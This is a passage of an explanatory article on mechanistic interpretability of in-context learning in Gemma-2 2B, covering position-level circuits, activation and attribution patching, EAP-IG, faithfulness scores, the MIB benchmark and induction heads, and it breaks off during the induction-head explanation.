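# Circuits behind in-context learning in Gemma-2 2B and other small open-weight language models

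## What is in-context learning, and what is a circuit?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training fixes). A prompt with N worked examples followed by a query for the model to complete is called a few-shot prompt. Researchers can study the effects of ordinary training by comparing the weights before and after, but they have to explain in-context learning through the computation that the model runs while it processes the prompt, because the weights stay the same. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations, researchers try to isolate the part of that computation that produces a given behaviour, which they call a circuit.

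### A prompt with three examples

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits of this kind in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind. One of the paper's prompts will serve as a running example. It lists three countries with their capitals and stops after a fourth country. A tab separates each country from its capital, and a newline follows each pair.

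| | Input | Separator | Output | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Moldova (x_1) | tab (t_1) | Chisinau (y_1) | newline (n_1) |
| Example 2 | Georgia (x_2) | tab (t_2) | Tbilisi (y_2) | newline (n_2) |
| Example 3 | Tanzania (x_3) | tab (t_3) | Dodoma (y_3) | newline (n_3) |
| Query | Germany (x_4) | tab (t_4) | ? | |

The correct answer is "Berlin". For a prompt with N examples, the query is x_(N+1) and the last separator, where the model predicts its answer, is t_(N+1). Models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a name like Chisinau may take several. Because the number of tokens varies between examples, Bakalova and colleagues treat all the tokens of one input or output as a single position.

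The prompt contains no instruction, and "Germany" and a tab alone could also be followed by a currency, a translation or the same word again. The model's weights presumably already store the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the three pairs only narrow down which fact about Germany the model should output. The answer therefore depends on both the task and the query. Information about both has to reach t_4, the last position, because the model computes its prediction from its internal state there.

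How much the examples contribute is easiest to see on another of the study's tasks, in which the model must repeat a word with a capital first letter. Gemma-2 2B got 39% of the test prompts right with one example and 97% with three. (The rise is not smooth: with five examples accuracy was 80%, and with seven 98%.)

### How information moves in a transformer

Gemma-2 2B is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,304 numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

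h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions, Attn for the layer's attention heads, and MLP for its multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward network. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs in earlier layers, and it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

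In Gemma 2, the sum differs slightly from the equations because the model normalises both the input and the output of every attention and MLP block, as described in its technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024). The output normalisation rescales the combined output of a layer's heads before it enters the residual stream, so the size of one head's contribution depends partly on what the other heads in its layer produce.

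An attention head does its work separately for each position. At position j it computes a query from the residual stream there, and a key from the residual stream at every position up to and including j. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives each position a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each position also supplies a value, a second vector computed from its residual stream. In the notation of Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, with the letters changed to avoid a clash, the head then adds this vector to the residual stream at position j:

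z_j = p_1 v(r_1) + p_2 v(r_2) + … + p_j v(r_j)

where r_i is the residual stream at position i, v(r_i) its value and p_i its weight.

Suppose that a head at t_4 puts a weight of 0.3 on each of the three capitals and 0.1 on Germany. It then brings a weighted sum of four value vectors to t_4. Each of those vectors can encode more than the word at its position. If a head in a lower layer has already moved information about Moldova to the position of Chisinau, the value vector there can reflect the pair. Two attention steps, from x_1 to y_1 and then from y_1 to t_4, can therefore carry the relation between a country and its capital to t_4, where the model makes its prediction, even if no head at t_4 puts any weight on Moldova itself.

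The sum runs only over positions up to j, so information flows only from left to right. Tbilisi cannot affect the representation of Chisinau, which comes before it. Dodoma comes after both of the earlier pairs, so its representation can contain information from each of them. The examples in a few-shot prompt are therefore not interchangeable inside the model, but whether later examples actually contain information from earlier ones has to be tested empirically.

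An MLP, by contrast, applies the same function to every position independently, so the MLP that processes Germany can use information about Dodoma only if attention has already moved it there. Normalisation also works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so every route from an example to t_4 is a chain of attention steps. Bakalova and colleagues base their search on this fact.

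It also limits what such a search can find. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge, but Bakalova and colleagues do not interpret MLPs. A map of attention routes may show how the task "give the capital" gets to t_4 without showing where in the network "Germany" turns into "Berlin".

### Circuits, and three claims about them

One can draw a model's computation as a graph, with its components as nodes and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Under this definition, researchers can choose which kind of component to use as nodes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads,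 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They explained this behaviour with 26 heads, grouped into seven classes.

Bakalova and colleagues start with a coarser, position-level circuit, whose nodes are the positions of the prompt and whose edges are permitted flows of information between them. The running prompt has 14 positions and hence 91 left-to-right pairs. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads, so a graph with a separate edge for each head would have 18,928 edges between positions, too many to reason about one by one. The coarse graph is less detailed. An edge such as y_1 → t_4 combines every head in every layer, and including it in the circuit only allows information to pass that way. Bakalova and colleagues therefore describe these circuits as upper bounds on the flow of information.

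Both circuits perform a task across a set of prompts. Other researchers trace the computation behind a single prompt, which may involve components that matter little for the task in general.

The claim that a model has a circuit for a task can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It can mean that the circuit is necessary: without it, performance collapses. Researchers test this by ablation, overwriting the circuit's activations with uninformative ones. Or it can mean that the circuit is sufficient, so that performance survives when they ablate everything else. If M is some measure of performance, Barez and colleagues score the two claims as follows:

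necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(all but the circuit ablated) / M(full model)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly. If ablating the circuit leaves 9 correct answers, necessity is 0.9. If the circuit alone produces 72 correct answers, sufficiency is 0.8. Sufficiency, the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is intact, is also called faithfulness, though Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it passes both the necessity and sufficiency tests.

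The remaining claim is completeness, meaning that the circuit leaves out nothing relevant. It is the hardest to establish because networks can have redundant routes. If either of two routes can perform the task alone, cutting just one does no harm, so neither looks necessary. A circuit that contains only one of them could then get a perfect sufficiency score while missing half of the mechanism. If the model instead needs both routes together, each is necessary but not sufficient.

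In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) disabled certain connections and found that performance fell. Bakalova and colleagues accept that these connections matter but point out that the experiment could not show whether they were enough on their own. In their own test, they keep the proposed circuit, ablate the other connections between positions, and count the correct answers.

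They do not claim that their circuits are complete. They wanted small, sufficient circuits, and where two groups of connections each raised accuracy substantially, they kept the group that allowed fewer paths. An arrow missing from their diagrams is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use that connection. Wang and colleagues assessed completeness, along with faithfulness and minimality (whether the circuit contains anything superfluous), and reported that the criteria supported their explanation but also exposed gaps in it. Circuits need some criterion of size because the whole model is trivially sufficient and complete, but explains nothing. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

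### Two measures under one name

The scores above depend on M, and the literature on in-context learning uses two quite different choices of M. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) distinguish between them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model produces the correct output when given some input-output pairs (ten, in their experiments) and a query. The running prompt is a test of this kind, and Bakalova and colleagues set out to trace the circuit behind this behaviour.

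The other goes back to Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and involves no tasks. It uses the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In long texts, models tend to have a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the size of this drop. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling it the token-loss difference instead, and compute it over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public text collection.

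Both measure how much a model gains from its context, but a loss can fall for reasons that have little to do with inferring a task. For example, a name that appeared in the second paragraph is likely to appear again in the sixth, so a model that merely repeats it will have a lower loss late in the text than early on. The running prompt also ends well before its 50th token.

Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures depend on different attention heads. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, strongly influence few-shot accuracy but not the token-loss difference. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, show the opposite pattern. Two studies using different measures can therefore attribute in-context learning to different heads without contradicting each other.

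### Gemma-2 2B

Google DeepMind released Gemma 2 in 2024 in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 2*, the smallest has 2.02 billion parameters plus 0.59 billion in its embedding, the table that assigns a vector to each of some 256,000 possible tokens. The table is so large because the Gemma Team reused the vocabulary of Gemini, Google's flagship model family, which has to cover many languages.

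The model has 26 layers with 8 query heads each, which makes the 208 heads mentioned above. Each layer has only 4 sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. The two heads differ in their queries and in how they write their output, so they can weight the positions of a prompt quite differently. Counts of "heads" in Gemma 2 normally refer to query heads.

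Gemma-2 2B's layers alternate between local attention, which covers a window of 4,096 tokens, and global attention, which covers 8,192. The difference doesn't matter here, because few-shot prompts with three or ten short pairs fit easily inside the smaller window.

Training matters more for comparisons across sizes. The Gemma Team trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens by distillation, which means it learned to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to all possible next tokens, rather than learning from the actual next token alone. They trained the 9B model in the same way, but the 27B model without distillation. If a circuit found in the 2B model also appears in the 27B model, distillation probably didn't produce it.

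Gemma-2 2B is old and weak by the standards of 2026, and Google has since released newer models, beginning with Gemma 3 in 2025. Researchers still use it to study circuits because its weights are public and research tools for it already exist. They need access to the weights because they cannot overwrite a model's activations through a company's chat interface. Google's *Gemma Open Models* page lists Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers can use them instead of training their own, which takes a lot of compute.

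Performance also matters in choosing a model, because a circuit is hard to trace for a task that the model often gets wrong. Bakalova and colleagues report that Gemma-2 2B did better overall than six other models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, but its lead was too small to single it out on accuracy alone. Averaged over four tasks with ten examples each, Gemma-2 2B reached 94% and Microsoft's Phi-2 reached 92%. On countries and capitals, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 was ahead of Gemma, with 91% to 88%.

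Compute probably matters more. Bakalova and colleagues say a single patching run, which replaces chosen activations and measures the effect on the model's answers, takes about 40 minutes on one data-centre GPU for one task with three examples. With ten examples it takes about four hours, and the 9B and 27B models need even more compute. A full analysis requires many such runs, and even for the 2B model they limited their test sets to 100 prompts per task because of the compute required.

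## How do patching and attribution find a circuit?

To test a part of a model with activation patching, researchers run the model on the original (clean) prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks some of its information. They then replace one of the part's activations in one run with its value from the other and measure how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every component and connection takes a lot of compute, so since 2023 much of the work has tried to estimate the results from gradients instead.

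### Swapping one activation

Suppose the question is whether a particular attention head helps Gemma-2 2B to answer "Berlin" at t_4, the last separator of the running prompt. The corrupted prompt could pair the three countries with their currencies instead of their capitals: Moldova with "leu", Georgia with "lari" and Tanzania with "shilling". After Germany, the right answer would then be "euro". A common way to measure the answer is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token, before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The measure here is the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of "euro". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

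1. Run the model on the clean prompt. The logit difference is 6.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output at t_4. The logit difference is −4.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at t_4 with the stored vector and let the later layers continue from there. The logit difference is now 1.

The swap cost 5 of the 10 points that separate the two prompts, which is a lot for one head. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, call this quantity the indirect effect and write it as

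IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where m is the metric, x the clean prompt, a the activation and a′ its replacement. The "do" marks an intervention: the researcher sets a to a′ while the prompt stays the same. This makes patching better evidence than a probe, which is a classifier that learns to recognise the task from the head's output. As Bakalova and colleagues point out, a probe does not distinguish information that the model uses from information that it ignores.

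One can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the corrupted prompt and inserting the head's clean output. This tests whether that output alone can bring back "Berlin" when the rest of the prompt points to "euro". The two directions can give different results for the same head. If the model has redundant routes to the answer, corrupting one head does no harm but restoring it recovers the answer, so a search that only corrupts heads will miss backups. A search that only restores heads will miss those that work in combination, because restoring one without the other doesn't recover the answer.

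The direction of patching also matters when testing a whole circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares two similar-looking tests. In the first, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores clean activations inside the circuit, but these can still influence the answer through connections that the circuit leaves out. In the second, the researcher runs the clean prompt and corrupts every connection outside the circuit, so clean information can only travel through the circuit itself. Bakalova and colleagues use the second, stricter test for their position-level circuits.

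A few-shot prompt also contains more than one prediction to measure. Kharlapenko and colleagues first scored only the last answer, "Berlin" in the running example. With this scoring, task-relevant features in Gemma-1 2B, the model they studied, often seemed to harm the predictions for the other pairs. They suspected that the gradients weakened before reaching the earlier pairs, or that the model relied more on copying by the time it reached the last pair. They switched to a loss over every pair except the first, which on the running prompt would mean scoring "Tbilisi", "Dodoma" and "Berlin". Leaving out the first pair makes sense because the model has no example to learn from when it predicts "Chisinau".

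### What the corrupted prompt leaves intact

A patch removes only what differs between the two prompts. If a head's output is the same in both, swapping it does nothing, even if the model could not answer without it. So what the experiment tests depends on the replacement. Here is what several replacements would do on the running prompt.

| Source of the replacement | Information removed | Information kept |
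|---|---|---|
| France in place of Germany | The query | The task and all three examples |
| The same capitals paired with the wrong countries | The relation within each pair | The query, and the fact that the outputs are capitals |
| Random words in place of every country and capital | The query, the examples and the task | The separators and the layout of the prompt |
| An average over many prompts | Whatever varies among those prompts | Whatever they have in common |
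| Zeros | Everything | Nothing |

Researchers look for heads that carry the task by inserting a head's output from a valid prompt into one with shuffled labels, where the pairings are wrong, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely. If the labels are capital cities, they are all still capitals after shuffling. A head that carries only the fact "the output is a capital city" might therefore have much the same output on both prompts, and would then score low on this test.

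Activations averaged over many country-capital prompts still encode the task "give the capital", because all those prompts share it. Removing the task requires averaging over prompts with different tasks.

Miller and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary replacement value and can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. If performance then falls, it may be because the later layers received an input unlike any in training. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, give this as a reason to patch with activations from real prompts, which are values the component can actually take.

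Two studies reached different conclusions about separators, perhaps because they cut connections in different ways. Cho and colleagues zeroed the connections from each input x_i to its separator t_i, and from t_i to the output y_i. Performance fell, and they suggested that these connections carry information about the input. Bakalova and colleagues instead replaced the activations with values from a random-word prompt, and found that cutting the connections through the earlier separators did little harm. Their random-word prompt has the same separators in the same places, so the patch preserves the information that the prompt is a list of pairs, whereas zeroing destroys it. Cho and colleagues may therefore have measured the importance of the format rather than the input. The two studies also used different prompts (Cho and colleagues used the word "label" as a separator), so both findings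 may be correct for the prompts tested.

Miller and colleagues give a cleaner example, using a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, which excludes it from the circuit, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model, which includes it. Earlier work defined the true circuit by zeroing, and three automatic search methods failed to recover all of it. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by patching from another input, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The researchers conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit unless the ablation is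 also specified.

Position is also why token counts must match. Patching copies an activation from one place in a prompt to the same place in another. If "Chisinau" took three tokens and its replacement took one, every later token would move two places to the left, and the vector stored for the last separator would come from the wrong place. Even if researchers realigned the prompts, they would still change the distances between tokens along with the words. Bakalova and colleagues avoid this by giving each random replacement as many tokens as the original. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in all the models they test.

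Such pairs are easy to build for a few-shot prompt because its layout is fixed. They are much harder to build for natural text or behaviour over several steps, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason for methods that need no corrupted prompt.

### Patching a single connection

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later component that depends on it. If the answer gets worse, the patch alone doesn't show which of those components mattered. Path patching narrows the intervention to one route. Suppose that head A at y_3 sends information to head B at t_4. Because the residual stream that B reads is a sum, one can replace A's term in it for B alone:

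input to B = (all other terms) + z_A′

where z_A′ is A's output on the corrupted prompt. Every other component still receives A's clean output z_A. If the answer changes, the change must have come through B. (Gemma 2's output normalisation makes this separation only approximate.)

A route with one step is an edge, and researchers often call patching it edge patching. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their circuit in GPT-2 small, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits later work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of paths. Longer paths are more specific, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical, as Miller and colleagues note. Bakalova and colleagues apply the same idea to positions by corrupting the keys and values at one position only when a chosen later position attends to them.

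*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies path patching to Gemma-2 2B on a task in which the model must keep track of objects. The paper uses Gemma because patching a model with 70 billion parameters required too much compute. For an operation called "put", the researchers scored heads by path patching and set the cut-off where the scores levelled off, which gave four groups of 14, 2, 10 and 7 heads. The resulting circuit performed poorly, so choosing heads by their individual scores was evidently not enough. The researchers then added heads one at a time until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy, which brought the groups to 16, 4, 12 and 9 heads. For an operation called "description", the circuit did better than the full model, presumably because it excluded heads that suppress the right answer.

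Exact patching takes a lot of compute because each edge needs its own run of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes. Testing all of them on 100 prompts takes over three million runs. Counted the same way, Gemma-2 2B has more than 50,000 edges, and each run takes more compute.

### Replacing the patch with a gradient

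In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all of these effects together. It relies on the gradient, which training already uses to adjust a model's weights. The gradient of a loss L with respect to an activation a, written ∇L(a), records how fast L would change if each number in a increased slightly. If the loss behaved like a straight line between the clean value a and the corrupted value a′, its slope at a would be enough to predict its value at a′. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

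L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the attribution score:

estimated change in loss = (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′ for every component, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives a, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. These three passes are enough however many components the model has. A positive score means that corrupting the activation would raise the loss, so the activation helps the model to answer, while a negative score means that it hinders the model.

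Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extend the method to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z_u′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to the input of v. Because v's input is a sum, the same gradient applies to every edge that ends at v. The scores for tens of thousands of edges therefore need no further runs, only dot products of vectors that the three passes have already produced. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k.

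Researchers compared the circuits found by edge attribution patching with circuits that others had found by hand for three tasks. The main alternative they tested was ACDC, which removes edges one at a time with real patches. Edge attribution patching recovered the earlier circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks and somewhat worse on the third, with a small fraction of the computation.

Attribution can work even when its scores are poor estimates of the true effects of patching. Syed and colleagues plotted the scores against the true effects for each edge on a task about completing Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the slope of the fitted line suggested that the scores were about twice as large as they should have been. Individual scores are therefore unreliable as measurements, but a rough ranking can be enough to separate the few important edges from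 the thousands of irrelevant ones.

### Where one gradient goes wrong

The Taylor expansion assumes that a′ is close to a, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) spells out. Corrupted activations often aren't close, and a small example shows how large the error can be. Let a be a single number, the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative. The usual training loss is then

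L(a) = log(1 + e^(−a))

Suppose a is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 98% on the clean prompt and 27% on the corrupted one. The loss rises from 0.018 to 1.313, a true change of 1.295.

The gradient is L′(a) = −1/(1 + e^a), which is −0.018 at a = 4. Multiplying by a′ − a = −5 gives an estimate of 0.090, about one fourteenth of the true change. When the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, a small change in a hardly affects the loss, so the gradient is close to zero. The estimate gets worse as the model does better on the clean prompt, which is a problem because researchers prefer to study tasks on which the model does well.

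Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on explaining neural networks, replaces the single slope with the average slope between a′ and a. For a single number, the exact average gives the exact change, but in practice the average is estimated from a few points. Five equal intervals between −1 and 4 have midpoints at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The slopes there are −0.6225, −0.3775, −0.1824, −0.0759 and −0.0293, which average −0.2575. Multiplying by −5 gives 1.288, an error of less than 1%.

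| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|
| Clean value only (4) | 0.090 |
| Corrupted value only (−1) | 3.655 |
| Five points from 0 to 4 | 0.954 |
| Five midpoints | 1.288 |
| True change | 1.295 |

The gradient at the corrupted end overshoots almost threefold, so starting from the corrupted run would not have solved the problem. Hanna and colleagues combine integrated gradients with edge attribution patching in a method they call EAP-IG. Their formula uses evenly spaced points that include the clean end but not the corrupted one. In this example these are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give 0.954. This estimate is less accurate than the one from the midpoints, but its error is still about three and a half times smaller than with the single gradient.

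A more important difference from the example is that they mix the token vectors of the two prompts and run the model on five such blends. Moving each activation separately from its corrupted to its clean value, as in the example, would require separate runs for different parts of the model. With blended prompts, all activations change together, so the average gradient for an edge also reflects changes elsewhere in the model. The score is therefore not guaranteed to equal the effect of patching that edge alone, even with a very large number of blends.

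A different metric can also avoid a flat gradient. If the researcher measured the logit difference instead of the loss, the gradient in the example would be 1 everywhere and the estimate would be exact. In a real model, an early head's effect passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the logits, so some error remains. The worst choice for plain attribution patching is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patch moves the model's predictions. Before any patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP-IG can use the KL divergence because the gradient is not zero on the blends.

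### How much of the behaviour does the circuit keep?

A ranking of edges is not yet a circuit. Someone has to decide how many edges to keep and then test whether the model still works with the rest corrupted. The sufficiency ratio, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, can mislead if the corrupted model still gets some answers right. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, and the model gets 95% right on clean prompts and 50% on corrupted ones. A circuit that gets 55% right has 58% of the model's accuracy, although it barely beats guessing. Hanna and colleagues therefore subtract the floor:

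faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ its performance on corrupted prompts. The circuit in the example scores (55 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.11. A score of 0 means the circuit only matches the full model's performance on corrupted prompts, and 1 means it matches the full model's performance on clean prompts. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it can fall below 0. The simple ratio and the normalised score nearly agree when the full model gets almost nothing right on corrupted prompts, as one would expect if random words replace the whole prompt.

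Hanna and colleagues used this score to compare plain edge attribution, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In one task, which is close to the running example, the model should continue "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". On this task, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than plain attribution circuits at every size. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge between the token vectors and the first MLP too low. Exact patching was clearly better on the task about Mary and John, where its circuits quickly passed 0.8 while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6.

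EAP-IG outperformed plain attribution because it did better on the 50 or so most important edges, which largely decide whether a circuit works. Its total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking from patching.

The same experiments show that shared heads are weak evidence that a model solves two tasks in the same way, so resemblance to a known circuit is a poor substitute for a test. Hanna and colleagues took the circuits for two tasks, naming a capital's country and naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems), and ran each on the other task. The circuits shared many components (an overlap of 0.58). The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories.

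A more basic weakness of faithfulness scores is that they can depend on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues varied the test on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary and John task, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Corrupting edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from a single corrupted prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did corrupting every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The variant that best matched the original hypothesis corrupted separate edges at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100%.

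The score also depended on how it was calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio, but taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. The score also rose when more prompts were used to compute the average activations, and it varied with the order of the names. Scores for individual prompts ranged widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a respectable average can hide prompts on which the circuit scores far too high and others on which it fails. These results don't show that the circuit is wrong, but they do show that the 87% depends partly on the test, and that the researchers might have settled on other edges if they had tested differently. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method.

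They advise researchers to test a circuit at the level at which they define it. Bakalova and colleagues do this by both defining and testing their circuits in terms of edges between positions. Their scores still depend on corrupting prompts with random words, which preserves the prompt format, so their circuits explain how the model works out the task and the answer once that format is in place. A test with zeros would be harder and would probably require a larger circuit.

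### Which method finds better circuits?

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks, with the same corrupted prompts and the same test. Gemma-2 2B is one of its four models. Each method is tested on a series of circuits, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, instead of a single circuit, so that no method benefits from a cut-off that happens to suit it.

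Two scores summarise each series. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. It is 0 if circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model, and it rises if they do better or worse. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. A low CMD is the better goal for explaining how a model arrives at its answers, including its mistakes.

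These are the CMD values for Gemma-2 2B on three tasks: the Mary and John sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy school science questions. Lower values are better.

| Method | Mary and John | Colours | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
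| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Edge attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Scoring edges instead of whole components makes a large difference, partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole components cannot be as sparse. Patching from corrupted prompts instead of averages also matters. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test uses corrupted prompts too, which favors methods that score edges in the same way. Integrated gradients help much less on Gemma than the example with the flat loss might suggest, probably because MIB measures logit differences, which don't flatten out as the model becomes certain. Blending activations instead of prompts gives similar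 results, but the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across all models and tasks.

The same method reaches a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B on the Mary and John sentences. This means that, averaged over all circuit sizes, its circuits prefer the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. They would be seriously wrong as a description of how Gemma-2 2B completes the sentence, because they leave out something that weakens this preference in the full model.

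Exact edge patching was too slow to run on Gemma. On GPT-2 small it was among the best methods, with a CMD of 0.02 on the Mary and John sentences. On the small model Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG, even though gradient methods like EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that edge patching and attribution patching both test each edge while the rest of the model is intact. Testing a circuit corrupts thousands of edges at once, and the sum of their separate effects may be a poor guide to the combined effect.

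Later entries to the benchmark have therefore worked on combining scores and choosing edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised the CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another removed edges that helped on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. This was the only new method with results for Gemma-2 2B. Its CMD values on the three tasks above were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.03, practically the same as for EAP-IG.

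Two 2026 papers propose ways to reduce the errors in attribution scores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes combining the attribution estimates with some real patches. In the example with the flat loss, adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at the clean value raises the estimate from 0.090 to 0.311, which is better but still far below 1.295. This term uses the curvature only at the clean value, so the estimate can remain poor if the loss bends mostly elsewhere.

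Some researchers now claim less for these rankings. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) keep the 1,000 highest-scoring EAP-IG edges in 7-billion-parameter models and call the result an attribution summary, not a complete circuit. They use it to compare models at equal size, and run separate ablations to check that the selected parts matter.

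The benchmark results are only indirect evidence about in-context learning. Mueller and colleagues used prompts without worked examples because they considered it hard to separate in-context learning from the task that the examples demonstrate. Their edges also connect components, not positions, so a good CMD on MIB doesn't show that a method can tell the route through "Chisinau" from the route through "Dodoma". Bakalova and colleagues didn't need gradients to find routes between positions, because they tested edges in groups and had few enough groups to patch each one exactly. They needed a gradient method only afterwards, to find the heads behind each route.

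## Do induction heads or function-vector heads drive few-shot learning?

Researchers have proposed two sources of few-shot learning: induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and function-vector heads, which encode the task. The evidence now favours function-vector heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. However, the two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

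### Completing a repeated pattern

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the model later reaches "Mrs" again (treating each word as one token).

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head in a lower layer attends one position back and copies information about "Mrs" into the residual stream there.
2. At the later "Mrs", the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing "Mrs" as the preceding token. The key at "Dursley" now contains this, so the head attends to "Dursley".
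3. The head copies "Dursley" to the current position and raises its logit.

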